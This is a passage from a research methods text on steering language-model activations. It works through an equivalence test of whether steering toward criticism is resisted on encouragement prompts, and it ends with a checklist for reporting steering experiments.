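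The team therefore plans an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 in log-odds, which here is the difference between reaching 17% and reaching about 11%. It collects 3,000 responses per condition, 30 for each of 100 new prompts of each kind. Criticism rises from 12% to 57% on neutral prompts and from 2.1% to 15% on encouragement prompts. In log-odds, the gains are 2.27 and 2.11, a gap of 0.17. Resampling whole prompts gives a standard error of 0.17 and a 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.45, which lies within the margin.

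This result depends on the log-odds scale, so the team also checks it without using that scale. The team writes 20 neutral prompts about unusually sound plans, which the unsteered model criticises only 2% of the time. Steering raises this to 16%, nearly the same rate as on the encouragement prompts. A low starting rate therefore has about the same effect whether or not the task discourages criticism.

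The first vector was poor. The second has a smaller effect on encouragement prompts mainly because criticism starts out rarer there. Any resistance to the second vector at this strength is smaller than the margin the team set.

Resistance would have remained a possible explanation if steering had raised criticism on the encouragement prompts from 2.1% to only 3%, a gain of 0.37 instead of 2.27. The team would then build a vector from the encouragement prompts' own activations. If that vector raised criticism to about 15%, the earlier direction would have been wrong for those prompts. If criticism still stayed at 3%, the team would hold later attention layers at their unsteered outputs. If criticism then rose to 12% under the criticism vector but changed little under the unrelated ones, that would be good evidence that those layers had been counteracting the criticism vector.

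### Reporting checklist

- The exact model version, the layer, the token positions, and whether the vector was present throughout generation.
- The source of the vector, the number of examples behind it, and its agreement with examples not used to build it.
- The strength as a residual-norm fraction, the tokens used to calculate the typical length, and the full dose-response curve.
- All the layers and strengths searched for the target and control vectors, and the data used to choose between them.
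- The result for each control vector separately, including any that had an unexpected effect.
- The rate of the behaviour without steering and with a prompt that asks for it.
- The shares of target, on-task and broken responses at every strength, with the judge's instructions and its agreement with human labels.
- The distribution of effects across inputs, including the share that moved backwards.
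- The numbers of vectors, prompts and responses per combination, with intervals that allow for clustering by both vector and prompt.
- For a claim of no effect, the equivalence margin and the reason for choosing it before seeing the results.
- For a claim of recovery, the number of responses that left the task, all restarts whether or not they succeeded, and the restart rate after off-topic text without steering.
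- For a claim of counteraction, the components that opposed the vector, their response to unrelated vectors, and the change in the steering effect when the experimenter disabled them.
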